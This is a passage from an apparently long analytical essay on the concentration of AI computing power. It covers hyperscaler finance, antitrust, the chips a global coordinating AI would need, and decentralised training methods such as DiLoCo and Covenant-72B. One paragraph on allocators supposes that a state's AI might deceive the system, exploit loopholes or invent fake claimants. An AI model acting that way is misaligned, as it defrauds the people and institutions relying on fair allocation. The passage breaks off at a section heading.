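Electricity contracts work in a similar way. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that had not started and other obligations. These cover computing equipment, buildings and energy. Some claims on the grid are less firm. In *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, Sharma (2026) points to two American utilities that are promoting their merger with a pipeline of over 130 gigawatts of demand from large customers. He considers much of it speculative.

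Finally, suppliers finance their own customers. Sharma describes a loop in which Microsoft, Google and Amazon invest in OpenAI and Anthropic, the laboratories spend money on their investors' clouds, and the investors book that spending as revenue. The investors also book a gain when the laboratories' valuations rise. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. A small cloud company can't offer a laboratory billions of dollars in return for its business, so it loses the largest customers before it can compete on price.

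Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, an Indian government policy body, complained in November that one company, which she didn't name, was becoming "the de facto bank of AI". According to The Tribune, she said such arrangements were not necessarily fraud but made real demand hard to measure. But these arrangements don't permanently tie laboratories to one supplier, since Anthropic and OpenAI both rent from several.

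### Is it a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is an industry in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than two or more could. Water pipes are the usual example, since a second set under the same street would add cost without delivering more water. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman see similar economics in parts of the AI industry and want regulators to act before the market settles.

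In its strong form, the argument is that a leading company can start a feedback loop. It raises enough money for a training run that its rivals don't dare to match, offers the model cheaply or free, gains a huge number of users, and uses their data to improve the next model, which attracts more users. Even without the data, having more users helps because it spreads the cost of training. A model that costs $1 billion to train costs $1 per user with a billion users and $100 per user with ten million.

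EUV lithography comes closest to a natural monopoly. TSMC's case is less clear, because a natural monopolist's unit costs should keep falling as it produces more, and TSMC has almost run out of spare capacity. Its factories were heading for 100% utilisation at the end of 2026. To grow further, it must build new ones, as a rival would. The rival would be at a disadvantage because it doesn't yet know how to match TSMC's yields, but it could in principle learn.

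The description fits the lower layers poorly, since market shares there change fast. SK hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 58% to 50% in one quarter, while Samsung's rose from 21% to 33%. In cloud computing, Amazon's share fell by three percentage points in a year and Google's rose by three. Google's cloud revenue grew by 103%, compared with 39% for Amazon's. The spending race is also evidence of rivalry, because a secure monopolist would have little reason to spend so much on new capacity that its free cash flow turned negative.

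Mark Jamison (2026) goes further in *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, calling the claim that a few dominant firms will stifle innovation "mostly wrong" and criticising European regulators for treating size as a problem. He may be right about innovation, but a market can innovate quickly and still have very few suppliers. Rivalry among the hyperscalers gives someone who wants to run a global coordinating AI better terms and a choice of host, but they still depend on a hyperscaler for hosting.

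### Neoclouds and home-made chips

The combined cloud market share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google fell only from 62% to 61% in a year, because Google gained almost as much as the other two lost. Neoclouds are growing quickly, though, and CoreWeave now has 2% of the market. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time.

Many neoclouds also supply the large operators. Microsoft signed a nearly $20 billion contract with Nebius and is one of CoreWeave's main customers, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). When Microsoft disclosed in October that outside suppliers were delivering capacity late, shares in CoreWeave and Nebius fell by about 5%. Investors were already worried that higher interest rates would make the neoclouds' borrowing too expensive and that lenders might withdraw.

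Chips that customers design for themselves have a better chance of reducing concentration, at least in Nvidia's layer. Google now supplies TPUs to other companies' data centres, including through Oracle and the company Crux AI, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026). Amazon says it installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which would be over two million a year, but it doesn't say how many are its own design. A newcomer could therefore buy advanced AI chips from a supplier other than Nvidia, but the main alternative comes from a hyperscaler. Custom chips also increase demand on TSMC. According to 권, TSMC received orders for both custom chips and graphics chips like Nvidia's as its market share rose by four percentage points in a year.

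### What a bust would do

The boom might end in a bust, as the railway booms of the nineteenth century did. According to an opinion article in Mint, companies are likely to overinvest because many are racing for a market that will support only two or three. Interviewed in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026), Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator compares J.P. Morgan's forecast of $5 trillion in investment by 2030 with AI revenue in the tens of billions.

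Since April, AI revenue has become harder to dismiss. Synergy attributes about a third of the cloud market to AI-specific services, or roughly $56 billion in the third quarter. The four largest investors spent $210 billion in the same quarter. The comparison is a little unfair to them, since the equipment will earn money for years and some of it has nothing to do with AI. But part of the $56 billion comes from laboratories spending money that their cloud suppliers invested in them.

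Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a railway-style crash could increase concentration by letting dominant firms absorb their rivals, unless regulators act first. Neoclouds look like the obvious targets. CoreWeave, for example, depends heavily on a single customer. If such a customer stopped renewing its contracts, a neocloud with large debts might have to sell itself, and the customer would be well placed to buy it.

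The opposing case is that a crash would put cheap machines on the market. Lenders who seize a failed company's chips have no use for them and will sell at whatever price they can get, so universities, public bodies and small companies could buy them for far less than they originally cost. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* accepts that earlier infrastructure booms had widespread benefits, but argues that the conditions for this are now missing because hyperscalers can capture much more of the value created by those who build on their infrastructure. It suggests that open-weight models could be this boom's useful legacy.

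Chips also age faster than railway track. About 65% of Google's recent technical investment went into servers and networking equipment, which have a useful life of six years. If creditors took two years to sell this equipment, a third of its useful life would be gone. The other 35% went into data centres, which last longer, but only a buyer with money for new chips could fill them.

If rents halved, a project with $1.8 billion a year could rent 100,000 to 240,000 H100e, twice as many as at 2026 prices. That would help a modest system, but it is still far fewer than frontier developers use.

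Wheeler's outcome also requires the giants to have money when their rivals run out. They could save over $100 billion a quarter by halving their investment, but commitments like Alphabet's $924 billion limit how quickly they can cut back. A government rescue would help them keep what they have. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Scherer urges policymakers to refuse one, arguing that it would make others absorb the losses from the companies' gamble.

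### What competition authorities have done

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, has mostly gathered information. In January 2025 its staff published a report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. According to Sharma, the report explains how trading cloud services for equity ties promising laboratories to the companies they might otherwise displace, and makes it harder for new cloud companies and independent laboratories to compete. As a staff report, it does not rule on whether anyone broke the law. Sharma also mentions reports that the FTC is scrutinising Microsoft's AI and cloud practices.

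Sharma wants enforcers to make the companies sell their stakes in one another, partly to keep one company's failure from spreading to the rest. The laboratories would then need other investors, which they may be able to find now that OpenAI and Anthropic are moving toward stock market listings. These sales would not by themselves create new owners of data centres.

The law also did little to limit how the hyperscalers built their fleets. They mostly ordered chips and put up buildings, which left merger regulators nothing to block. In a bust, the companies would be buying rivals, which regulators could block, but timing would still be a problem. Baer and Wheeler (2026) argue in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the fact is too slow for technology markets. A three-year case starting in late 2026 would end after most of the memory and lithography contracts described above had expired.

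## How much computing power would such a system need?

A million AI agents working for governments and institutions would need about 25,000 H100e. Giving everyone on Earth as much AI output as an employee of a large technology company uses would take about 46 million H100e, more than twice what the world had bought by the end of 2025. Both figures come from a short calculation with rough inputs, some of which could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. But the figures differ by a factor of almost 2,000, so the size of the service affects the estimate more than most of these errors do.

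### From tokens to chips

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word. To produce each token, a model runs a calculation with its parameters, also called weights. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1 trillion parameters but activates 32 billion per token. Each active parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition, or 2 floating-point operations (FLOP).

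Suppose that the system uses a model with 50 billion active parameters, which makes 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and that each H100 achieves 10% of its peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 8-bit precision. Each H100e then produces

(0.10 × 2 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (2 × 50 × 10⁹) = 2,000 tokens per second

and dividing the tokens needed per second by 2,000 gives the number of chips.

| Service | Tokens per second | H100e |
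|---|---|---|
| A million agents for governments and institutions, at 50 tokens a second each | 50 million | 25,000 |
| Light service: 8 billion people, at 10,000 tokens a day each | 930 million | 460,000 |
| Heavy service: 8 billion people, at 1 million tokens a day each | 93 billion | 46 million |

Token counts are a poor measure of how much work gets done. According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, the light service would give each person the equivalent of 36 seconds to six minutes of skilled work a day, enough for a few questions and answers but not for much bargaining. The heavy service would provide one to ten hours a day. Meta's employees were already using about that much in spring 2026, at roughly 1 million output tokens a day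 each. On tasks the model can do, the million institutional agents running nonstop would do the work of between half a million and five million people on eight-hour days.

A newcomer could afford the institutional service. Its 25,000 H100e would cost just under $1 billion a year at the $4.50 per H100e-hour that Google pays SpaceX. The light service would need about a quarter of all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The heavy service would take nearly all of the world's stock even around the end of 2026, when that stock should pass 46 million H100e if it keeps growing by 2.6 times a year.

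### Why chips run so far below their peak

The 10% assumption needs defending because it looks wasteful. *How fast can an LLM go?* lists an H100's memory speed as 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so the chip can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. At 8-bit precision, each weight takes one byte and needs only 2 operations per token. A chip serving one user would therefore spend almost all its time waiting for data from memory.

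Operators get around this by batching: they read each weight once and use it for many users' tokens. By the same arithmetic, a chip must serve about 300 users at once before its calculations take as long as its reading. However, larger batches make each user wait longer. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off between the cost per token and how fast each user receives tokens. A coordinating system that reviews treaty drafts overnight could use large, slow, cheap batches, but agents that bid against each other in real time could not.

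*How much AI inference can we do?* derives the 10% figure from a cost estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, in which a cluster of 128 older Nvidia chips produces a million tokens for $4.90. At $1 per chip-hour, this implies that each chip produces about 60 tokens per second, a tenth of the theoretical maximum. Training reaches about a third of the maximum. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's inference reaches between 5% and 30%.

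### What changes the estimate

Doubling a model's active parameters doubles the arithmetic. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, but Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 has between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters. The 50 billion used here is therefore at the low end for a frontier model of 2025.

Long inputs can matter even more. A model has to process the whole request before it writes anything, and it stores intermediate results for each token it reads. It reads those results back every time it writes a new token. A system that compares forty states' fishing laws would constantly process long inputs.

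Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much output slows as inputs get longer. It models Kimi K2.6 running on Nvidia's two main types of Blackwell chip, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and adjusts its speed estimates to fit 111 real test runs. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, all those chips together could generate 20 billion tokens per second. The total falls to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input and to 500 million with 128,000.

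Since 40% of the world total is about 8 million H100e, these results work out to 2,500, 750 and 60 tokens per second per H100e. The simple estimate of 2,000 is therefore about right for short requests, but more than 30 times too high for very long ones.

People also don't spread their requests evenly over the day. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes that commercial services use only half their capacity on average because they need the rest for peaks. A global service might need less spare capacity because its users sleep at different times. The estimate for the million agents needs no extra capacity for peaks because it already assumes that they all work at once.

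The table changes one assumption at a time. The rows for long inputs use the speeds for Kimi K2.6, which is somewhat smaller than the model in the other rows.

| Changed assumption | Million agents | Light service | Heavy service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25,000 | 460,000 | 46 million |
| 300 billion active parameters | 150,000 | 2.8 million | 280 million |
| Chips reach 5% of peak speed | 50,000 | 930,000 | 93 million |
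| Chips reach 30% of peak speed | 8,000 | 150,000 | 15 million |
| 25,000 tokens of input per 1,000 of output | 67,000 | 1.2 million | 120 million |
| 128,000 tokens of input per 1,000 of output | 800,000 | 15 million | 1.5 billion |
| Half of capacity kept for peaks | 25,000 | 930,000 | 93 million |

OpenAI's fleet suggests that the estimate for the light service is too low. According to Epoch AI, the company served around a billion users in 2025 and divided its compute about evenly between inference and research. If that split still held in December, OpenAI was using about 870,000 H100e for inference. At the same rate, eight billion people would need about 7 million, 15 times the estimate. Heavier use probably explains part of the gap. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services were generating perhaps 20 trillion tokens a day in autumn 2025, about 20,000 per user. The rest could come from larger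 models and longer inputs. For a worldwide service of the quality ChatGPT offered in 2025, several million H100e seems a better guess than half a million.

### Training the model

The largest training run with a published estimate is still the one for Grok 4, the model xAI released in July 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To finish a run of that size in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) with chips at 30% of their peak speed, a developer would need

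5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.30 × 2 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 96,000 H100e

A separate page from Epoch AI gives 246 million H100-hours for the same run, or about 102,000 chips for 100 days. Both numbers rely on the same vague public statements by xAI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost $490 million at about $2 per chip-hour and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At the rate Google pays SpaceX, the run would cost $1.1 billion.

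Nearly $2 billion a year might rent 50,000 to 120,000 H100 equivalents, which could do this in 80 to 195 days. That is a sensible length for a training run. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms.

No comparable public estimate exists for the largest closed models of 2026. Even for 2025, Epoch AI labels its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "speculative". *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that the largest models of 2026 took 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train and have 1.3 trillion active parameters. Such a training run would need about 250,000 H100e for 100 days, and a model of that size would multiply every inference estimate above by 26. These are an outsider's guesses, although the training figure is lower than Grok 4's compute extrapolated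 at the recent growth rate of fivefold a year.

The final training run is also only a small part of what a developer spends on compute for research and development. Most of the rest goes to experiments, synthetic training data and models that are never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) draws on the stock market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI.

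If the same shares applied to a run like Grok 4's, and research chips cost as much per hour as training chips, the whole programme would use between 120,000 and 275,000 H100e for a year. Our $2 billion project would need all its chips for anywhere from one year to more than five, leaving none to serve users during that time.

A follower can skip some experiments because it knows what has worked for others. It can also train on the output of a stronger model. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. This may explain MiniMax's higher share, but Z.ai is also a follower and its share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to show whether followers generally have higher shares.

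Compute for the final training run is only a loose guide to a model's quality. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that GPT-5 had a smaller final run than its predecessor, though its development as a whole probably used more compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessments did not find Grok 4, despite its scale, markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. A project that bought 96,000 H100e without people who knew how to use them could easily end up with a mediocre model.

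### Does it have to match the frontier?

These estimates don't specify how good the model must be. By an absolute standard, it only has to be good enough for its task. Translating a draft treaty accurately, for example, doesn't get harder when someone else has a better translator. By a relative standard, it has to cope with parties that have stronger AI and may use it to deceive or outmanoeuvre the system.

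An adviser comes closest to having to meet only the absolute standard. A broker, for example, has done its job if it understands forty states' positions and finds a deal that all of them prefer to no deal. A state with a better model could still mislead the broker about what it wants, and might get a better deal that way. But the other states can check the proposal with their own advisers and reject it, which limits the damage.

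Parties bound by an allocator's decisions can't reject them, so they have more to gain by cheating. A state's AI might look for loopholes in the rules or invent thousands of fake claimants for vaccine doses. Suitable rules can reduce the advantage of superior intelligence. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders who know what an item is worth to them can do no better than bid exactly that, so a cleverer agent gains nothing by being devious. This doesn't prevent collusion or fake identities, and many things states would want to allocate don't suit a simple auction. Still, an allocator with simple rules and good identity checks could probably use a model well behind the frontier.

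The relative standard is hard to avoid for an enforcer like Goertzel's AI nanny, because it would have to find and stop a laboratory that was hiding its work with the help of the best AI in the world. A laboratory has little reason to confront an enforcer it can't beat. But the computing power needed depends on what the enforcer polices. Counting the chips in declared data centres takes inspectors and records, and a modest model could help with both.

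### Cheaper models and a moving frontier

A fixed level of AI performance gets cheaper to reach every year, although researchers disagree about how much. Epoch AI found that the price per token of matching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the score. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, the price fell by a factor of 40 a year. The data end in early 2025, and the fastest falls were the most recent, so they may not have lasted.

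Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a much slower fall in cost, of 5 to 10 times a year. They measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which, unlike a price per token, accounts for newer reasoning models writing far more tokens to reach an answer. They also had almost ten times as many models for each benchmark and covered a later period, from April 2024 to November 2025.

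*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives the most recent estimate and the slowest decline. It builds an index of the price per token, adjusted for the models' capability, from January 2025 to July 2026. The index fell by 0.51 a year in natural logarithms, or about 40%. A conventional index that only follows models already on sale fell by about 7%, because most of the improvement came in new models priced close to those they surpassed. The 40% estimate depends heavily on how one measures capability, and it doesn't establish whether completed work became cheaper, which also depends on how many tokens the work takes.

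These results conflict less than they seem to. Someone who needs a fixed level of performance can switch to the cheapest model that reaches it, and Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure the resulting saving. This is also closer to the situation of a coordinator with a fixed task. I would trust the estimate of 5 to 10 times over the larger figures because it counts the extra tokens.

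Prices include profit margins, which a project with its own chips doesn't pay. For such a project, the efficiency of the algorithms is a better guide. Gundlach and colleagues estimated it from open-weight models, which any company can offer and which therefore sell close to cost, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. About a threefold improvement a year remained. If that continued, the light service would need

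460,000 ÷ 3² ≈ 51,000 H100e

after two years, for the same quality of output. The improvement may be slower for undemanding work. In the same study, the price of the lowest band of scores on the science questions fell by only 1.7 times a year, compared with 31 times for the highest.

Meeting the relative standard gets more expensive over time. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. About half of the progress on the science questions was associated with higher spending on inference. Keeping up with the frontier therefore takes more chips to run the model as well as to train it.

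Suppose the leading laboratories keep quadrupling their compute each year and a project wants to match that growth. If it starts with 100,000 H100e, it will need 1.6 million two years later. According to Epoch AI, the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.35 times a year, so the project's spending on chips would have to roughly triple every year (4 ÷ 1.35). Better algorithms wouldn't help it catch up, since the laboratories would have them too. An enforcer that had to match the frontier would need a frontier developer's budget for as long as the laboratories kept expanding, whereas an adviser could run the same model for years on a shrinking number of chips.

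### Data, access and consent

Even with enough chips, the system would need data. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* predicts a shortage of training data from 2027 and estimates that the largest models of 2028 would need 4.5 times as much as is available. A separate and probably worse problem for a coordinating AI would be getting accurate information from states. To divide a fishing quota, for example, it would need to know what each fleet caught, and a state that under-reported its catch would mislead a large model as easily as a small one.

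To put its answers into effect, the system would also need access to customs databases, payment systems and ministries' files. Governments restrict this access for good reasons, and a system that could read forty countries' negotiating instructions would be a major target for spies. Without governments' permission, the system could do little, even with enough computing power to run a million agents.

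## Could it be trained on computers pooled over the internet?

Decentralised training, in which machines with different owners train one model over the ordinary internet, works for fairly large models. By March 2026, at least 70 participants had used it to train a 72-billion-parameter language model that scored roughly as well as one Meta released in 2023. Training it took about a thousandth as much computation as training Grok 4. Decentralised training probably won't produce a frontier model this decade, mainly because nobody has assembled enough machines.

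### The 5,000-year calculation

When many chips train one model, each group of chips usually holds a copy of the model and processes part of each batch of text. From its part, each group computes a gradient, a list of numbers for how to adjust each weight. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment. This keeps the copies identical, but after every batch each group has to send and receive about as many numbers as the model has weights.

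Data-centre networks can carry over 400 gigabits per second, according to the survey *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long ordinary training would take at that speed for a model like DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. With 32 bits per number and one trip each way, one update takes

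2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 716,000 seconds

or about 8 days. All 235,000 updates would take more than 5,000 years. By the same arithmetic, participants who wanted to finish each exchange within ten minutes could train a model of only about 600 million parameters.

Distance is a much smaller problem for the large operators because they can lay their own cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. The links would carry 6 petabits per second, 100 million times the speed of a home upload. They would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. A project that relies on other people's internet connections has to reduce how much data its machines send.

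### Exchanging updates less often

In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind let each participant train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. One round works like this:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model, θ.
2. Participant *m* trains its copy for *H* steps on its own share of the data and ends up with weights θₘ.
3. The *M* participants average their changes: Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ(θ − θₘ).
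4. An "outer" optimiser uses Δ to update the shared copy. It also carries over part of the previous rounds' movement, which worked better in tests than simply averaging the weights.

With *H* at 500, participants communicate 500 times less. In the DeepSeek example this would cut more than 5,000 years to just over ten.

The copies drift apart while they train alone, and this can harm the result. In the main experiment, though, eight participants training a model of 150 million parameters reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary synchronised training with the same amount of computation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Making eight times as many ordinary updates one after another gave 14.72 but took eight times as long. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%.

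Adding participants also increases the model's prediction error. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared the loss, another measure of prediction error, of DiLoCo and ordinary training on the same total amount of text, with *H* set at 30. The table gives DiLoCo's loss relative to ordinary training, so a positive number means DiLoCo did worse.

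| Model size | 1 participant | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million parameters | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, which is encouraging. But a difference of 1% in loss is larger than it sounds, because loss falls slowly as training compute rises. Epoch AI estimates from these results that going from one participant to eight is like dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, 10,000 participants would need

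1.5^(log 10,000 ÷ log 8) ≈ 6

times as much compute as a central cluster for the same quality. This is a long way to extrapolate from eight participants. The original DiLoCo experiments went up to 64, and the returns were poor. Going from 8 participants to 64 used eight times as much computation but only improved perplexity from 15.02 to 14.96. Ordinary training also gains little from very large batches, so the infrequent exchanges may explain only part of this.

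### Smaller updates, sent in the background

Participants can also shrink each update. Quantisation uses fewer bits for each number, and sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both lose information, but a participant can recover some of it by storing what it didn't send and adding it to the next update, a technique called error feedback.

The 72-billion-parameter run combined all of these. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how each participant divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent the 64 largest from each. Each number took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, instead of the usual 32, so the update shrank by a factor of

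(4,096 ÷ 64) × (32 ÷ 14) ≈ 146

Participants also trained for 30 steps between exchanges, which makes the total saving about 4,400-fold. A saving of that size would cut the time calculated for DeepSeek to a little over a year.

Participants in this run trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues give an upload limit of 110 megabits per second, but at that speed one compressed update, which is about 16 billion bits, would take 143 seconds to upload, so the real connections were probably faster.

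Each participant also downloaded everyone else's update, so the amount each had to download grew with the number of participants. That is manageable with 20 participants but would be unworkable with 10,000. *SPICE* (2026) proposes that each participant exchange sparse updates with a few others, who change from round to round, and illustrates the scheme with 16 copies of a model.

Another remedy, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and synchronises one fragment at a time while training continues. Each fragment arrives a few training steps late, but this has little effect on the model's quality if the delay is short. When the fragments are also sent as 4-bit numbers, the method needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training, according to Epoch AI.

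Google has since removed the need for all participants to stay synchronized. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a central program updates each fragment once a minimum number of participants have reported, and leaves out the rest. Google's researchers simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. The chips did useful work 40% of the time when they trained as one group and 86% of the time when they trained as 16 groups. The large operators therefore benefit from these methods too, and they have far more chips to use them on.

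### Splitting the model between machines

DiLoCo requires each participant to hold the whole model. For Covenant-72B this meant a server with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which hardly anyone has at home. The company Pluralis Research splits the model instead, so each machine holds only a few of its layers.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agora* how this worked in a public run from May to June 2026. Pluralis split an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages, with several machines holding copies of each stage. A coordinating program sent a piece of text to a machine in the first stage, passed the result to a machine in the second, and so on to the last. The program then went back through the same machines in reverse order so each could compute its gradient.

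The difficulty is the size of the intermediate results. A stage produces 5,120 numbers per token, so a text of 4,096 tokens produces 671 megabits, which take over three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis designed the model so that about 51 numbers per token were enough to reconstruct all 5,120, which cut the transfer time to roughly 0.03 seconds. The weights on machines with copies of the same stage also diverged, so the machines averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps, reaching each weight once every 400 steps.

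Splitting a model into stages gets easier as the model grows. If the layers are twice as wide, each stage sends twice as much data but does four times as many calculations, so its chips spend less time waiting. In the live run, delay was a bigger problem than bandwidth. The most distant machines processed about 40% fewer batches than the nearest, although they also tended to have slower chips.

Overall, the pool processed 63% as much text per unit of computing capacity as a cluster of H100s would have. The model it trained had a slightly higher loss than a centrally trained model that used the same compression and partial averaging. This comparison shows that using scattered, unreliable machines made the model only slightly worse, but it doesn't show how much better the model would have been without compression and partial averaging.

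### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better. At this stage, a model that has already learned to write tries to solve many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the chip time, and machines can do it independently. They download the model and send back text, without exchanging gradients.

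In the asynchronous version, the machines generating attempts can use a copy of the model that is two to five updates old, so no machine has to wait for the newest weights. But the model then learns from attempts made by a slightly outdated copy, and the training machines have to process each attempt again with the current weights.

The start-up Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines helped to improve an existing model, QwQ-32B. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that did the training. The company trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a central cluster. Epoch AI thinks INTELLECT-3's success helps make larger decentralised runs possible. But it is also a bad sign for decentralised training that a company devoted to it chose a cluster for its more ambitious model.

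### What people have trained

Volunteers were pooling their machines well before these companies existed. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a community that used consumer hardware to finish a training run in 22 days. The same run would have taken over three months on a server with eight of Nvidia's older V100 chips.

The table lists the main recent runs. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token (2 to process the text and 4 to compute the gradient). The last column uses this rule for every run except Pluralis-8B, where Pluralis measured the total.

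| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved servers with 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience 40B, first run (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants only | 3 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 17 at a time on average, at least 70 in all | 5 × 10²³ |
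| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | About 60 outside machines at a time, 330 in all | 3 × 10²² |

Pluralis also trained two models of similar size in 2025, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 7.5 billion. It trained the smaller one on a volunteer network. In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues called Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind, and it still appears to be.

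Results have improved a great deal. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Consilience 40B scored 24.2%, about what guessing would achieve, and INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%. Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than the Meta model on some tests of common sense, such as HellaSwag (80.6% against 84.3%). Decentralised training evidently didn't ruin the model, though the comparison somewhat favours Covenant-72B, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and developers have since had years to find better training data.

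Anyone could also join Covenant-72B's training without approval, which created a risk of sabotage and free-riding. In each round, a validating program tested a sample of the updates by measuring how much each one improved the model's predictions. If an update helped more on random text than on the text its participant had been assigned, the participant got a negative score, since they had probably copied someone else's work. The program then selected at most 20 updates and scaled them so that no single one could dominate.

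### Who owned the machines

Pluralis restricted outside participants mostly to consumer graphics cards, but many of those cards were probably in rented or professionally hosted servers rather than volunteers' home computers. Of the outside machines, 55% had an Nvidia RTX 4090 or 5090, and another 22% had the L40S, a data-centre chip that became the most common type by the end. Participants needed at least 80 GB of memory, far more than an ordinary home computer has, and the median machine had 504 GB. A large group of machines also left at the same moment, which Avraham and colleagues suggest could have been caused by an outage at a compute provider or one operator's decision to withdraw.

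Pluralis supplied much of the hardware itself. It ran all the machines for the first and last stages, which had 30% of the pool's computing capacity, and four machines in each of the other five stages. If those four had the same chips as the rest of its fleet, Pluralis provided more than half of the total capacity. Its machines also did all the averaging, and new machines got their copy of the weights from cloud storage. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", although they want later versions to work without those nodes.

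The pool was equivalent to about 40 H100s. Since it ran at 63% of a cluster's efficiency, roughly 25 H100s in one place could have done the same work in the same 40 days. Renting them would cost about $110,000 at the $4.50 per GPU per hour that Google pays SpaceX. At this size, pooling machines helps develop the method but doesn't yet provide more compute than a small project could buy.

Covenant-72B depended even more clearly on professional hardware. Seventeen participants each had eight B200s, Nvidia's most expensive data-centre chips, for a total of about 136. They exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, a large American internet company, and coordinated through Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for supplying compute.

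No hyperscaler owned the model from either run, so both were largely independent in ownership. Their independence in hosting is doubtful, because nobody has published where all the participants' servers were. They had no independence in supply, because the machines ran on Nvidia chips.

### Could pooled training catch up?

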